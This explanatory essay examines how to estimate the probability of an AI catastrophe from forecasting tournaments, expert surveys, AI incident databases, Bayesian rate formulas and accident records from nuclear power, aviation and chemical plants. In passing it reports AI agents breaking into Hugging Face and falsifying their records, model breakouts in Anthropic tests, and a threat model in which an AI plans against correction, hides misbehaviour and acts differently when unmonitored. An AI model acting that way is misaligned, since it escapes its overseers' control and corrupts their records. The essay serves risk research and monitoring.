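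Forecasting an AI catastrophe also requires forecasting AI progress, which both AI systems and the humans in the tournament have underestimated. In summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. Astral Codex Ten counts this among a series of annual underestimates. One possible reason is that good forecasters usually start from past rates and adjust them slightly, which works badly when the rate keeps changing. Some experts reply that these misses amount to a single piece of bad luck, because different AI abilities improve together.

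If AIRO's models still underestimate progress, their risk forecasts are probably too low. Prompting them to assume faster progress may not fix this. The institute found in 2025 that AI models were significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. Its researchers also told Astral Codex Ten that when someone prompts a model to adopt the views of people who expect very fast progress, it raises all its estimates about AI without working out the consequences. This is a reason to be wary of AIRO's factor of 1.42.

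In Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that no validated model or method supports any of these probabilities, and that governments should not base costly policies on them. They don't object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises LEAP. Their point about validation seems correct, but it applies to low figures too. In the adversarial collaboration, the sceptics' 0.12% has no more of a track record than their opponents' 20%, so a government can't use the argument to treat the risk as negligible.

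Parity on short questions makes it likely that AIRO's models account for relevant news and the exact wording of a question, and avoid elementary mistakes with probabilities. One cannot assume the same of five traders on a Manifold market. But parity gives very little reason to prefer the models' 6% for 2050 to the 2% of LEAP's experts.

### The Delphi study of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a study that MIT and the University of Queensland published in June 2026, gives much higher figures. It surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries over three rounds in late 2025, using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and then revise their answers. The experts rated 24 types of risk and put the chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 above 10% for 18 of them.

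According to Qazinform's *What catastrophes could AI cause by 2030?*, the highest estimates were 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, 21% for weapons and cyberattacks, and 18% for concentration of power. LEAP's experts gave 0.3% for an AI catastrophe by 2030, about a seventieth of the 21.5% estimate.

Most of this difference comes from what counts as "catastrophic". LEAP's question requires more than 800 million deaths. In the Delphi study, a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy, civil rights or privacy is enough. If AI-generated propaganda helped to destroy free elections in several large countries, many experts would call that catastrophic, but it would not count towards LEAP's question.

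The definition doesn't explain the whole difference, though. LEAP's harm event has the same $100 billion threshold and requires only 50 deaths, and the panel's forecasts imply a chance of about 16% by the end of 2031. The Delphi experts gave a higher probability to harm from weapons and cyberattacks alone, over a period one year shorter. Including damage to democracy presumably raises the Delphi figures, and LEAP counts only single events. But the way the Delphi study collected and summarised its answers probably raised its figures too.

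Its experts divided their probability among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. People who are unsure tend to spread probability fairly evenly across the options they are given, and an expert who divided it equally would put 20% on the catastrophic level. The highest results are close to 20%, so they may partly reflect this habit. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* adds that when the experts assumed cost-effective countermeasures, five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed above 5%. The list includes risks as different as bioweapons and discrimination, so at least one of them probably has a less than 5% chance of becoming a catastrophe within five years.

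The study also reports means, while LEAP and AIRO report medians. Among the AI researchers whose answers Kauk used for comparison, the mean was 16.2%, more than three times the median.

Readers also can't combine the 24 figures into a total, because the risks overlap heavily. If a state released an AI system too early and the system attacked a power grid, the attack could count under three risks: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and competition between developers. Eighteen risks of 10% each would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 if they were independent, but these are not. The order of the ratings is more useful than their size, because the same definition, format and averaging method applied to every risk.

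IDM compares these results with the probability of human extinction from AI in the 2022 tournament, which it gives as "near 3 per cent". That was the median among the tournament's AI experts. Superforecasters gave a probability about one-eighth as high on the same question.

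## Can the record of AI incidents be turned into a rate?

Forecasters who want firmer evidence than expert opinion can start from the record of past incidents. Several public databases collect cases in which AI did harm, and their totals are growing quickly. A rate for small incidents is hard to calculate because nobody knows how many went unreported, or how much AI use to compare them with. Disasters as large as LEAP's harm event (50 deaths or $100 billion of damage) rarely go unreported, but there are no clear cases caused by AI to count.

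### What the databases count

The AI Incident Database accepts any "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated. Contributors submit news articles, court filings and social media posts, and editors decide which of them describe a new incident. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen et al., 2026) reports that 123 named contributors sent 84% of all submissions, so the total depends heavily on how much time a fairly small group spends submitting reports.

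According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor uses language models to sort news about AI into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. An incident is an event that has directly or indirectly harmed health, property, communities or the environment, disrupted critical infrastructure, or violated rights. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. These definitions are broad. In November 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed Norway's restrictions on new data centres as a hazard, because data centres might cause energy shortages. Its incidents included 850 job cuts at the airline Qantas and an AI assistant's deletion of a law professor's lecture notes, which he later recovered.

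Other incident collections add less evidence than their number suggests. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a tracker that uses language models to reclassify reports from the AI Incident Database, so the tracker's trends are not independent of that database. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) discusses the AIAAIC Repository, which includes sudden events that became public, even if they only might have caused harm.

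The most quoted yearly totals come from the AI Incident Database by way of Stanford University's AI Index. They are 149 incidents for 2023, 233 for 2024 and, according to the security blog RockCyber, 362 for 2025. The 2025 total is 55% higher than the 2024 total, close to the 50% yearly rise that Booth (2026) reported in TIME for 2022 to 2024. The OECD's list of incidents and hazards is far longer. It grew from about 17,048 entries in mid-September 2026 to about 18,935 in mid-November. That is about 34 a day, a pace at which the list gains as many entries in eleven days as the AI Index counted in all of 2025.

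Hazards explain part of this difference, since they made up more than a third of the OECD's entries when Mengesha and colleagues counted them. Duplicates explain more of it, because the monitor groups articles about the same event for only four days, and later articles are likely to become separate entries. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases of chatbots and self-harm, they found 77 matching entries for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, three individual cases remained.

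The AI Incident Database has fewer duplicates, but its growth partly reflects what its editors look for. It added 101 entries from August to October 2025 (Atherton, *AI Incident Roundup*, 2025), 108 in the next three months (Atherton, *AI Incident Roundup*, following edition, 2026), and 148 from May to July 2026 (Atherton, *AI Incident Roundup*, 2026). At least 15 of those 148 concern Kosovo, a country of under two million people, because Atherton had noticed manipulated videos around its election and searched back through the local news. Only about a third of the first 122 entries in that batch describe events from those three months, and one describes an event from 2020.

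Entries have come even faster since then. The highest incident number on the AI Incident Database's home page was 1828 in mid-November 2026, 210 more than at the end of July. A yearly trend requires sorting these entries by the date of the event, and the latest years will be undercounted until the editors catch up.

### Reporting, use and harm per use

Even a perfectly consistent database would mix three quantities:

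recorded incidents = share of incidents recorded × amount of use × incidents per use

Epidemiologists call the second quantity exposure. Depending on how much exposure grew, incidents per use could have risen or fallen while recorded incidents rose by 55%. If people used AI three times as much in 2025 as in 2024 and the same share of incidents was recorded, incidents per use would have fallen by almost half (1.55 / 3 = 0.52). If use had not grown, incidents per use would have risen by 55%.

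Mengesha and colleagues separate the three quantities by defining the harm and the opportunity for it narrowly, then estimating each for two successive periods. Their clearest case is self-driving cars in the United States. A federal regulator requires companies to report crashes in which, for example, an airbag opened, a car needed towing or someone went to hospital. The number of crashes it recorded almost doubled, from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025.

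The regulator's crash data don't include a matching total of miles driven. An industry association's figures imply about 57 million miles in 2024. For 2025, Mengesha and colleagues started from milestones announced by Waymo, the largest operator. These imply that Waymo's cars had driven about 170 million miles in total by December. Waymo accounted for 49% of the industry's miles on one estimate and 68% of the industry's crash reports. Mengesha and colleagues used the average of these two percentages as Waymo's share of miles, and estimated that the whole industry had driven about 300 million miles to date, including about 187 million in 2025.

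| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported crashes | 537 | 1,021 | × 1.9 |
| Miles driven | 57 million | 187 million | × 3.3 |
| Crashes per million miles | 9.4 | 5.4 | × 0.58 |

The crash rate fell by 42% while the number of crashes nearly doubled. Waymo's share is the weakest step in this calculation, but changing it doesn't change the direction of the result. The rate for 2025 would be about 7.5 crashes per million miles with a share of 68%, and about 4.4 with 49%. Mengesha and colleagues ran a simulation that allowed for errors of roughly 10% in the crash counts and 50% in the miles. It gave a 91% chance that use had grown while crashes per mile had fallen, a combination they call "mitigating". Most of these crashes only damaged property, so the trend might have been different for deadly crashes.

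Their study of chatbots reaches the same label on much weaker evidence. They estimated that Americans had about 4 million conversations with chatbots about suicide or self-harm in 2024 and 12 million in 2025, and that the chatbots encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in 2.4 million and 4 million of them. That share fell from 60% to 33%. But the researchers calculated the numbers of bad conversations by multiplying all such conversations by failure rates based on OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT, so dividing by all conversations just gives those rates again. The improvement is therefore the one OpenAI reported on its own set of difficult conversations, applied to every company's chatbots. It may well be real, but none of it comes from the incident record. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025, which alone would have suggested that the problem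 was getting worse.

Mengesha and colleagues found no usable trend for AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial companies or for deepfake scams. Attackers don't publish how often they try, and failed attempts mostly go unreported. This is a serious gap, because cyberattacks were among the routes to disaster that LEAP's forecasters most often expected.

### More reports from the same number of incidents

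An incident has to pass six steps before it appears in a database. Someone must notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved, keep a record and report it. The database must then pick up the report, and the event must fit its definition. If half of the incidents that reached each step passed it, only 1.6% of all incidents would appear. If companies then became more open, so that three-quarters passed the reporting step instead of half, the count would rise by 50% even if the number of incidents stayed the same.

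Something like this happened in the summer of 2026, when the Hugging Face case prompted Anthropic to search its records and it found break-ins by its own models. Without that search, the break-ins would probably not be in any database. The cluster of disclosures from July onwards therefore shows that companies had begun to look, but it is much weaker evidence that agents had begun to misbehave more often.

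New laws can have the same effect. California's SB 53 gives developers of the most capable models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition covers some events that hurt nobody, such as a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, uses the same definition. According to Sidhu and colleagues, an earlier version of the act tied safety incidents to harm on the scale of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. Changing the definition changes how many reports a regulator receives, even if the models behave the same way. In November 2026, Australia's prime minister announced a regulator that will also require rapid incident reports.

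Mengesha and colleagues expect these duties to produce little new public data, because the laws in California and New York don't require anyone to publish the reports, and the European Union has no mandate to combine the reports it receives or share them with the public. Voluntary disclosures and press attention probably account for more of the increase in 2026 than these duties do.

A constant reporting bias would barely affect a trend. If databases recorded 2% of incidents every year, the 2% would cancel when we compare two years, and Mengesha and colleagues rely on this. But the share of agent incidents recorded almost certainly rose in 2026, and nobody knows by how much, so comparing 2025 with 2026 is less reliable than comparing 2024 with 2025.

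The OECD tries to correct for press attention by also showing incidents as a percentage of all AI news. That percentage has fallen, even though the number of incidents has grown. But AI news is a poor stand-in for AI use. If journalists write twice as many articles about AI companies' share prices, the percentage falls even if no system has become safer. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) divides the reports into 14 themes and traces which gain or lose coverage relative to the others, which again measures attention. The OECD also changed its method in November 2024, switching from older machine-learning techniques to language models, and has been reclassifying earlier entries since then.

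### No disasters so far

For disasters as large as LEAP's harm event, changes in reporting matter much less. The problem is how to get a rate from a record with few cases, or none. Statisticians have a standard formula for this. Suppose an event has happened k times in the last T years. If we knew its yearly rate, the formula for a constant hazard rate would give the chance of getting through the next t years without it. Since we don't know the rate, we average that chance over all possible rates, with more weight on those that fit the record better. The result is

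chance of at least one event = 1 − (T / (T + t))^(k + a)

The fraction in the brackets is the share of the whole period, past and future, that we have already observed. When the past is long and quiet and the future period is short, the fraction is close to 1 and the chance of an event is small. Past events increase the exponent, which raises the chance.

The value of a depends on the prior, which is what we assume about the rate before looking at the record. A uniform prior treats all yearly rates as equally plausible and sets a to 1, which works like adding one imaginary event to the record. The Jeffreys prior puts more weight on low rates and sets a to 1/2, which works like adding half an event. Its advantage over the uniform prior is that it gives the same answer whether we describe the danger as a number of events per year or as an average wait between events.

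Take LEAP's harm event and assume that it has not happened by the end of 2026. The end of 2050 is then 24 years away. If we count from the end of 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT, we have four years without a disaster. With the Jeffreys prior, the chance is

1 − (4 / 28)^(1/2) = 1 − 0.38 = 0.62

or 62%. The table repeats the calculation for two earlier starting points and for the uniform prior.

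| Start of the count | Years without a disaster | Jeffreys prior | Uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2022, after ChatGPT's release | 4 | 62% | 86% |
| End of 2012, when the boom in deep learning began | 14 | 39% | 63% |
| End of 1956, after the workshop that made "artificial intelligence" the name of a field | 70 | 14% | 26% |

The evidence is the same in all six cases: no disaster has occurred. The answers still range from 14% to 86%, because they depend almost entirely on the start date and the prior.

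LEAP's median expert also gave 62% by the end of 2050, but the match is a coincidence and doesn't confirm the estimate. Anyone free to choose the start date and prior can reproduce almost any forecast the panel made. For example, counting from 2012 with the uniform prior gives 63%, although someone who prefers those assumptions should reject the ones that led to 62%. The 39% in the table is similarly close to the 35% that LEAP's median member of the public gave.

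The formula also gives the same probability to every event that AI has not caused since 2022, however implausible the event is. AI has not killed a tenth of humanity in that time, so the formula gives a 62% chance that it will by 2050, whereas LEAP's experts gave 2%. A forecaster who considers one event less plausible than another has to build that judgment into the prior, and a prior based on knowledge of AI is itself a forecast made before looking at the record.

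Even the count of zero is open to dispute. Atherton's list includes a deadly US strike on an Iranian primary school in February 2026, in which an AI-enabled targeting system was "reportedly implicated". If an inquiry found that AI had driven the strike and that at least 50 people had died, k would be 1. Using the Jeffreys prior, the chance of another such event by 2050 would then be 95% counting from 2022 and 78% counting from 2012, in both cases more than thirty percentage points higher than with k = 0.

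The choice of prior quickly matters less as the number of events grows. After four years without an event, the chance of one in the following year is 11% with the Jeffreys prior and 20% with the uniform prior. After four years with five events, the chances are 71% and 74%. The method is therefore most useful for frequent, minor incidents, which databases record least reliably.

### Counting use instead of years

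Calendar years are a crude measure of exposure, because an AI system that nobody uses can't cause an accident. The formula works just as well if T stands for all past use and t for future use. Suppose use doubles every year. If it was 1 unit in the first year, then 2, 4 and 8, the total so far is 15 units, and next year will add 16. So next year's use is about as large as all past use combined, and the fraction in the formula is one half. With the Jeffreys prior, the chance of a first disaster next year is

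1 − (1/2)^(1/2) = 0.29

or 29%, compared with 11% if use had been steady for four years.

If use has long grown by the same factor g each year, the chance for the next year with the Jeffreys prior simplifies to 1 − 1/√g. Growth of 50% a year gives 18%, doubling gives 29% and tripling gives 42%. Tripling is plausible, because self-driving miles and the chatbot conversations in the study by Mengesha and colleagues both grew at least threefold between 2024 and 2025.

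Counting use makes the start date almost irrelevant. If use has doubled every year, the last four years contain fifteen-sixteenths of it, and leaving out everything before the end of 2022 only changes the 29% to 30%. But the result now depends on how fast use will grow, especially over long periods. Doubling every year until 2050 would multiply yearly use by 17 million, which makes a disaster practically certain under the formula. Even if use doubles only until 2031 and then stays level, the chance by 2050 is about 95%.

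By this reasoning, LEAP's 62% looks rather optimistic. With the Jeffreys prior, the chance reaches 62% when future use is only six times all past use, which will happen during 2029 if use keeps doubling. Someone who accepts this prior and still gives 62% for 2050 must expect use to level off very soon or each use to become much safer.

As use becomes safer, each use counts for less exposure. If harm per use halves every year while use doubles, each year is as dangerous as the one before, and the chance of an incident after four years without one is again 11%. Self-driving cars became safer between 2024 and 2025, but far too little to offset their growth in use. Miles grew by a factor of 3.3 and crashes per mile fell to 0.58 of their earlier level, so crashes still grew by a factor of 1.9. For a type of accident that had never happened and followed the same trend, the chance in the next year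 would be 27%, compared with 45% without the improvement in safety.

Harm per use can also rise. Companies are giving agents access to bank accounts, customer data and industrial equipment. A billion emails drafted without a disaster are weak evidence about an agent that controls a power station. A forecaster who thinks that only the newest agents could cause a disaster should leave out nearly all past use. The remaining record barely limits the rate, so the estimate depends even more on the prior.

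### What companies would have to publish

For rogue AI incidents, Bouke proposes measuring exposure in attempts, the successive tries an agent makes at its task. The closest thing to a published rate is Anthropic's figure of one affected test run in about 23,500, based on only six cases. If these cases were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from one in 64,000 to one in 11,000. But they affected only three organisations, so they may not have been independent, in which case the uncertainty is larger.

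That rate also comes from tests in which Anthropic had told its models to hack. If it held for ordinary use, a million agent tasks a day would lead to about 43 break-ins daily. Nobody has reported anything like that. Ordinary tasks are presumably much safer, but some break-ins may also go unnoticed. Without data on ordinary use, we can't tell how much each of these accounts for the lack of reports.

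Large numbers of agents can make a rare event likely. If each of N agents has a chance p of breaking out, and they act independently, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − p)^N

With Anthropic's rate and 10,000 agents, this comes to 35%. Bouke warns against assuming independence where agents share a model, a task or an environment. Without independence, we can say only that the probability lies between p, which is almost zero here, and N times p, which is 43%.

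To estimate a rate for agents at work, researchers would need the following from each company, separately for agents with different permissions:

- the number of tasks and of attempts at each task, including those that went well
- how often agents tried something outside their task, and how often the environment blocked them
- how often agents stopped by themselves, and how often they ran out of permitted attempts

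The second item would separate an agent's tendency to overstep from the quality of its containment. The third matters because an agent that runs out of attempts might have broken out on the next one, while an agent that stops by itself would not have. None of the 102 safety evaluations in Bouke's audit reported everything needed. In 79 of them, the published results grouped agents that ran out of attempts with agents that failed.

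Companies would also have to agree on what counts as one incident. Sidhu and colleagues list this as an open problem, both for repeated failures and for a single failure that spreads across many copies of a model. The Hugging Face intrusion could be one incident or about 700, one for each agent that joined in. Either count is defensible as long as the exposure uses the same unit. Someone who divides one intrusion by millions of agent runs will get a rate several hundred times too low.

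Automatic monitoring alone would miss some incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38% of the incidents. Those were ordinary failures, and agents that falsify their records would be harder to spot.

Collecting enough good data would still take a lot of use. A company would need about three million tasks without a breakout to show with 95% confidence that its agents break out less than once in a million tasks. It would also have to check those tasks well enough to know that no breakout had occurred.

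## What can accidents with earlier technologies say about AI?

Operators of nuclear reactors, airliners and chemical plants have decades of accident records and fairly good data on how much the technology was used. AI companies lack such records. The older records can be used to estimate how often large accidents happen. They also show how quickly accidents become rarer as they get bigger, which some forecasters use to estimate the chance of an AI disaster far worse than any so far.

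### Nuclear reactors

Exposure to nuclear power accidents is measured in reactor-years, where one reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year. In a core melt, the fuel overheats until it melts and may release radioactive material. *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects* (Rose and Sweeting, 2018) counts four core melts in 14,766 reactor-years up to the end of 2011, or one in about 3,700, with a 95% confidence interval from one in 1,442 to one in 13,548. The four were at Dumfries in Scotland, Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. Three reactors melted at Fukushima, but they count as one case because the same tsunami caused all three.

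In a 1975 safety study, the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, estimated one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years. At that rate, the expected number of core melts worldwide by the end of 2011 was 0.7, and the chance of four or more was under 1%.

How far the record exceeds the estimate depends on what counts as an accident, as it does for AI incidents.

| Source of the count | Accidents | Reactor-years | One accident per |
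|---|---|---|---|
| The book chapter *General Conclusions* | 11 core melts | 14,400 | 1,300 reactor-years |
| Rose and Sweeting | 4 core melts | 14,766 | 3,700 reactor-years |
| World Nuclear Association's *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors* | 3 "significant" accidents | Over 20,000 | 6,700 reactor-years |
| The same page | 2 "major" accidents | Over 20,000 | 10,000 reactor-years |

The highest count presumably includes military and experimental reactors. The lowest comes from the nuclear industry's own association and leaves out Three Mile Island, where the reactor building contained the radiation.

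The estimates were even further off for the worst accidents. Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2012) found in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* that even the most cautious estimates implied about 0.1 large releases of radioactivity in the history of nuclear power, when there had been two to four. Accidents costing more than $1 billion were about a hundred times as frequent as the estimates implied. The engineers modeled each reactor as a closed system, so their estimates didn't account well for an earthquake or flood that damages several reactors and cuts off outside help. Specialists reply that most of these analyses never claimed to cover every kind of accident.

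Later estimates had the same weakness. In the early 2000s, calculations for American reactors gave a rate of one damaged core per 20,000 to 50,000 reactor-years. According to Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?*, one assessment found that the Fukushima accident raised the estimated risk enough to offset the reduction from thirty years of safety improvements.

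The AI forecasting questions most comparable to nuclear accidents are those about whether a rare, expensive accident will cross a harm threshold. Fukushima cost about $166 billion, enough to reach the damage threshold of LEAP's harm event, although the World Nuclear Association attributes no deaths there to radiation. The record of nuclear accidents is also a reason to be wary of any claim that an AI developer's safeguards will almost never fail together. But we can't correct AI estimates by multiplying them by five or a hundred, because there is no comparable engineering calculation for an AI takeover, and an AI, unlike a reactor, might look for ways around its safety systems.

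### Aircraft, chemical plants and trading programs

Aviation has the most encouraging record. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that an airline passenger's chance of dying fell from about one in 350,000 per boarding in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. The airline association IATA counted seven fatal accidents among 40.6 million flights in 2024, or about one per 5.8 million flights.

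This resembles questions about AI malfunctions in widely used products, such as self-driving cars. It also shows how slowly safety can improve. The risk per boarding fell by a factor of 39 in nearly fifty years, or by half about every nine years. That would be far too slow to offset AI use that doubles every year.

AI safety could improve faster than that because companies can update software overnight, though an update can also introduce new faults. In aviation, regulators approve design changes and investigators study crashes in detail, although this did not prevent the second 737 MAX crash. Mature high-risk industries also record near misses systematically, but Sidhu and colleagues note that AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

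European authorities record roughly 30 major accidents a year at about 12,000 hazardous chemical sites, or one per 400 site-years. An accident can count as major if it kills one person or causes a large leak that kills nobody, so few of these accidents would reach LEAP's threshold of 50 deaths. The worst chemical accident, at Bhopal in India in 1984, killed thousands. Chemical accidents resemble the infrastructure failures that LEAP's forecasters most often expected AI to cause. But a leak harms people near one plant, while a fault in an AI model can affect every site that uses it on the same day. A year of operation at a thousand plants running the same model therefore doesn't count as a thousand independent site-years.

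There is no good estimate of the rate of large failures in automated trading, because firms don't publish how much their programs run and can often keep their losses private. Small failures are easier to count. Neil Johnson and colleagues found 18,520 share-price crashes and spikes lasting less than 1.5 seconds between 2006 and early 2011, or about 14 per trading day. In one of the largest known failures, the American firm Knight Capital lost about $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a faulty software release.

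Manifold's question about a loss-of-control incident in 2026 counts damage from market disruptions, and Knight's loss was more than four times the question's threshold. Trading also resembles a world with many AI agents, because programs from different firms react to each other faster than people can follow. But exchanges can halt trading and sometimes cancel trades, while nobody can halt an agent that has copied itself to computers around the world or cancel what it has done.

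### Steinhardt's base rates

None of these technologies has had an accident anywhere near the size of a global catastrophe, so the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt looked at disasters of all kinds in *Base Rates for Catastrophe*. He took wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labour from lists on Wikipedia and divided each death toll by the world population at the time. He found 17 events that killed at least 1% of humanity in less than a decade. Eleven of them have happened since 1500, a rate of about 2% a year.

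He puts the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity at 0.2% a year, or about 5% over 25 years. This figure comes from a curve based on his data, in which the frequency of a catastrophe is roughly proportional to 1/r, where r is the share of humanity that dies. A catastrophe ten times as deadly is therefore about a tenth as frequent.

None of the eleven events since 1500 killed 10% of humanity; the worst, the Second World War, killed 3.1%. In about 2,000 years, only the Plague of Justinian in the sixth century (14.9%) and the Black Death (27.2%) killed more than 10%, which is a rate of 0.1% a year. The curve also fits poorly after 1500. It predicts that five or six of the eleven events would kill at least 2%, but only two did. The 0.2% estimate is therefore more likely to be too high than too low, unless the next century is unusually dangerous.

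Steinhardt thinks AI will make the world more dangerous. In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, he argues that something can affect the whole world only if it starts out very large, like climate change, or has a way to spread. Pathogens spread by copying themselves, and armies by coordinating. AI systems can copy themselves, and developers could probably train them to coordinate in much larger groups than people can. AI could also put people out of work and cause political unrest.

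On the other side, he notes that no earlier technology caused a catastrophe of this size and that AI could help prevent famines or make people richer. He concludes that AI adds about 10 percentage points to the 5% for the next 25 years. Those 10 points are his judgment, so about two thirds of the total doesn't come from historical frequencies. LEAP's experts gave a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050.

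His other reference class is the extinction of species. The background rate is about one extinction per species per million years. Between 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, as humans spread, about 34% of the larger mammals died out, compared with the 4% expected at the background rate. Among animals over a tonne, the losses were 79%. Losses were 67% in Australasia but 5% in southern Africa, where animals had evolved alongside humans. Changes in climate also contributed to the extinctions.

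These figures work out to a low yearly rate. If a third of species die out over 40,000 years, each has about a 0.03% chance of dying out in any 25-year period. A forecaster who gives a high probability for this century has to assume that AI would act far faster than Stone Age hunters did. That is plausible, but we can't estimate how much faster from the extinction record. Steinhardt also questions whether calendar years are the right unit for measuring risk. The world economy has doubled as many times since 1900 as it did in the 1,900 years before, so if danger grows with each doubling, catastrophes should be much more frequent now, but he doesn't see that in the data.

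### From small accidents to large ones

The 1/r curve is an example of a power law, in which the chance that an event reaches at least size S is

chance = C / S^α

C is a constant, and the exponent α determines how quickly events become rarer as they get larger. A toll of 800 million deaths, about a tenth of the world's population, is 8 million times as large as a toll of 100. The chance falls by that same factor if α is 1, but only by its square root, about 2,800, if α is 1/2.

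Sornette and colleagues suggest that accidents might follow such a law if an accident gets worse only by breaking through another safety barrier. If each barrier fails half the time and each failure multiplies the damage by four, an accident that does four times the damage is half as likely, which corresponds to an exponent of 1/2. Sornette and colleagues estimated an exponent of about 0.7 from the costs of 99 nuclear accidents. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, used a larger collection and got about 0.55 for accidents since 1980.

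When the exponent is below 1, one event can cause more damage than all the others combined. Fukushima accounts for about 60% of the total damage from the 174 accidents in the larger collection. After Three Mile Island, the median loss from a costly accident fell from $283 million to $77 million, apparently because of safety measures, but the largest accidents became more extreme. The average loss can therefore be high even if there has been a long run of minor incidents.

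These exponents let us extrapolate from LEAP's harm event. The experts' 62% probability by 2050 corresponds to an average of 0.97 such events. If we treat the event as one that kills at least 50 people, a global catastrophe is 16 million times as large.

| Exponent | Source | How much rarer a global catastrophe is | Chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Steinhardt's catastrophes | 16 million times | 1 in 17 million |
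| 0.7 | Sornette and colleagues | 110,000 times | 1 in 114,000 |
| 0.55 | Wheatley and colleagues | 9,200 times | 1 in 9,500 |
| 0.4 | The five costliest accidents in the same study | 760 times | 1 in 790 |
| 0.23 | Calculated to match LEAP's forecast | 48 times | 1 in 50 |

The results differ enormously because any error in the exponent compounds over such a large range. Lowering the exponent by 0.1 makes a catastrophe about five times as likely. The nuclear exponents also describe financial losses, not deaths. The costliest nuclear accident was less than 10,000 times as expensive as the smallest used to fit the curve, so extending the curve to a factor of 16 million is mostly guesswork.

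Still, LEAP's experts, in the last row, gave catastrophes a much higher probability than any of the accident records would suggest. Either they think AI accidents escalate far more easily than nuclear ones, or they expect most catastrophes to happen some other way.

### Do small and large harms have the same cause?

Extrapolation works only if the same process produces both small and large harms. That may not be true even of nuclear accidents. Wheatley and colleagues studied accidents on a scale where each step means ten times as much radiation released, and found that four clustered between 7 and 8, well above the curve that fitted the smaller ones. They call such outliers "dragon-kings" and suggest that beyond a certain point an accident becomes uncontrollable. The evidence is modest, since the test used only 15 accidents and the result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04). The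 evidence for financial damage was weaker still.

Their forecasts of large accidents are uncertain too. They gave a 50% chance of another accident at least as costly as Fukushima within 50 years. A later analysis, *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (2015), put the period at 60 to 150 years.

If the argument for AI takeover is right, small accidents are even less useful for estimating the chance of a takeover. In the model of successive barriers, each barrier's chance of failing does not depend on how the accident began. An AI system that plans against correction would look for the barriers it can beat, and might behave well until it could beat all of them. Similarly, a shop can estimate how often its cashiers will make big mistakes from how often they make small ones, but it can learn almost nothing from those mistakes about whether a manager who keeps perfect accounts will one day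 steal the money.

The incidents of 2026 look more like the cashiers' mistakes. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were clumsy, and investigators easily noticed the records they had falsified. This is evidence that current systems make visible errors before they can do great harm, but it is weaker evidence about future systems that are better at hiding what they do. If the incidents stopped, people who trust the accident record would conclude that AI had become safer, while those who fear a takeover could conclude that it had become better at hiding them. Researchers could not settle the disagreement with incident counts alone. They would also need to test whether systems behave differently when there is no sign of monitoring.

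### The case against any reference class

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024, reposted October 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no past events are similar enough to human extinction through AI to provide a rate. They see similarity as a matter of degree. Past tosses of a coin are an excellent guide to future ones. An insurer's estimate of car accident risk might change by 20% depending on the data used, which is still good enough to set a price. Political upheavals are harder to estimate from past events, and extinction through AI is much harder still. They say that animal extinctions and industrial accidents are no guide to whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

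Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts, and physics relates an asteroid's size to how often one hits the Earth and how much damage it does. Researchers can therefore extrapolate to estimate the frequency of larger impacts that nobody has seen. No such theory exists for AI, because the outcome depends on future inventions and on what governments do.

A good track record can't make up for the missing theory either, because scoring rules barely penalize exaggerated estimates of very small risks. Suppose two forecasters always know the true probability, but one of them never gives a forecast below 1%. Someone comparing their scores would need about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic rule, or about a trillion under the Brier score, to be confident which forecaster was better.

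Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion is mainly about government. They argue that a state shouldn't restrict what people may do on the basis of a guess, because it owes them a justification they could reasonably accept. Their example is a ban on releasing AI models openly, which would burden many companies and researchers. They want governments to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and to reject restrictions on AI development.

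Another problem, raised by a commenter on their essay, is that a forecast of AI risk can't easily leave out human efforts to reduce that risk. An estimate of asteroid risk can assume that nobody tries to deflect the asteroid. But people build AI, and making a system do what its users want is part of making a product. A forecast of 5% therefore combines the danger of the technology with a guess about how well people will manage it, and doesn't show how much any particular policy would reduce the risk.

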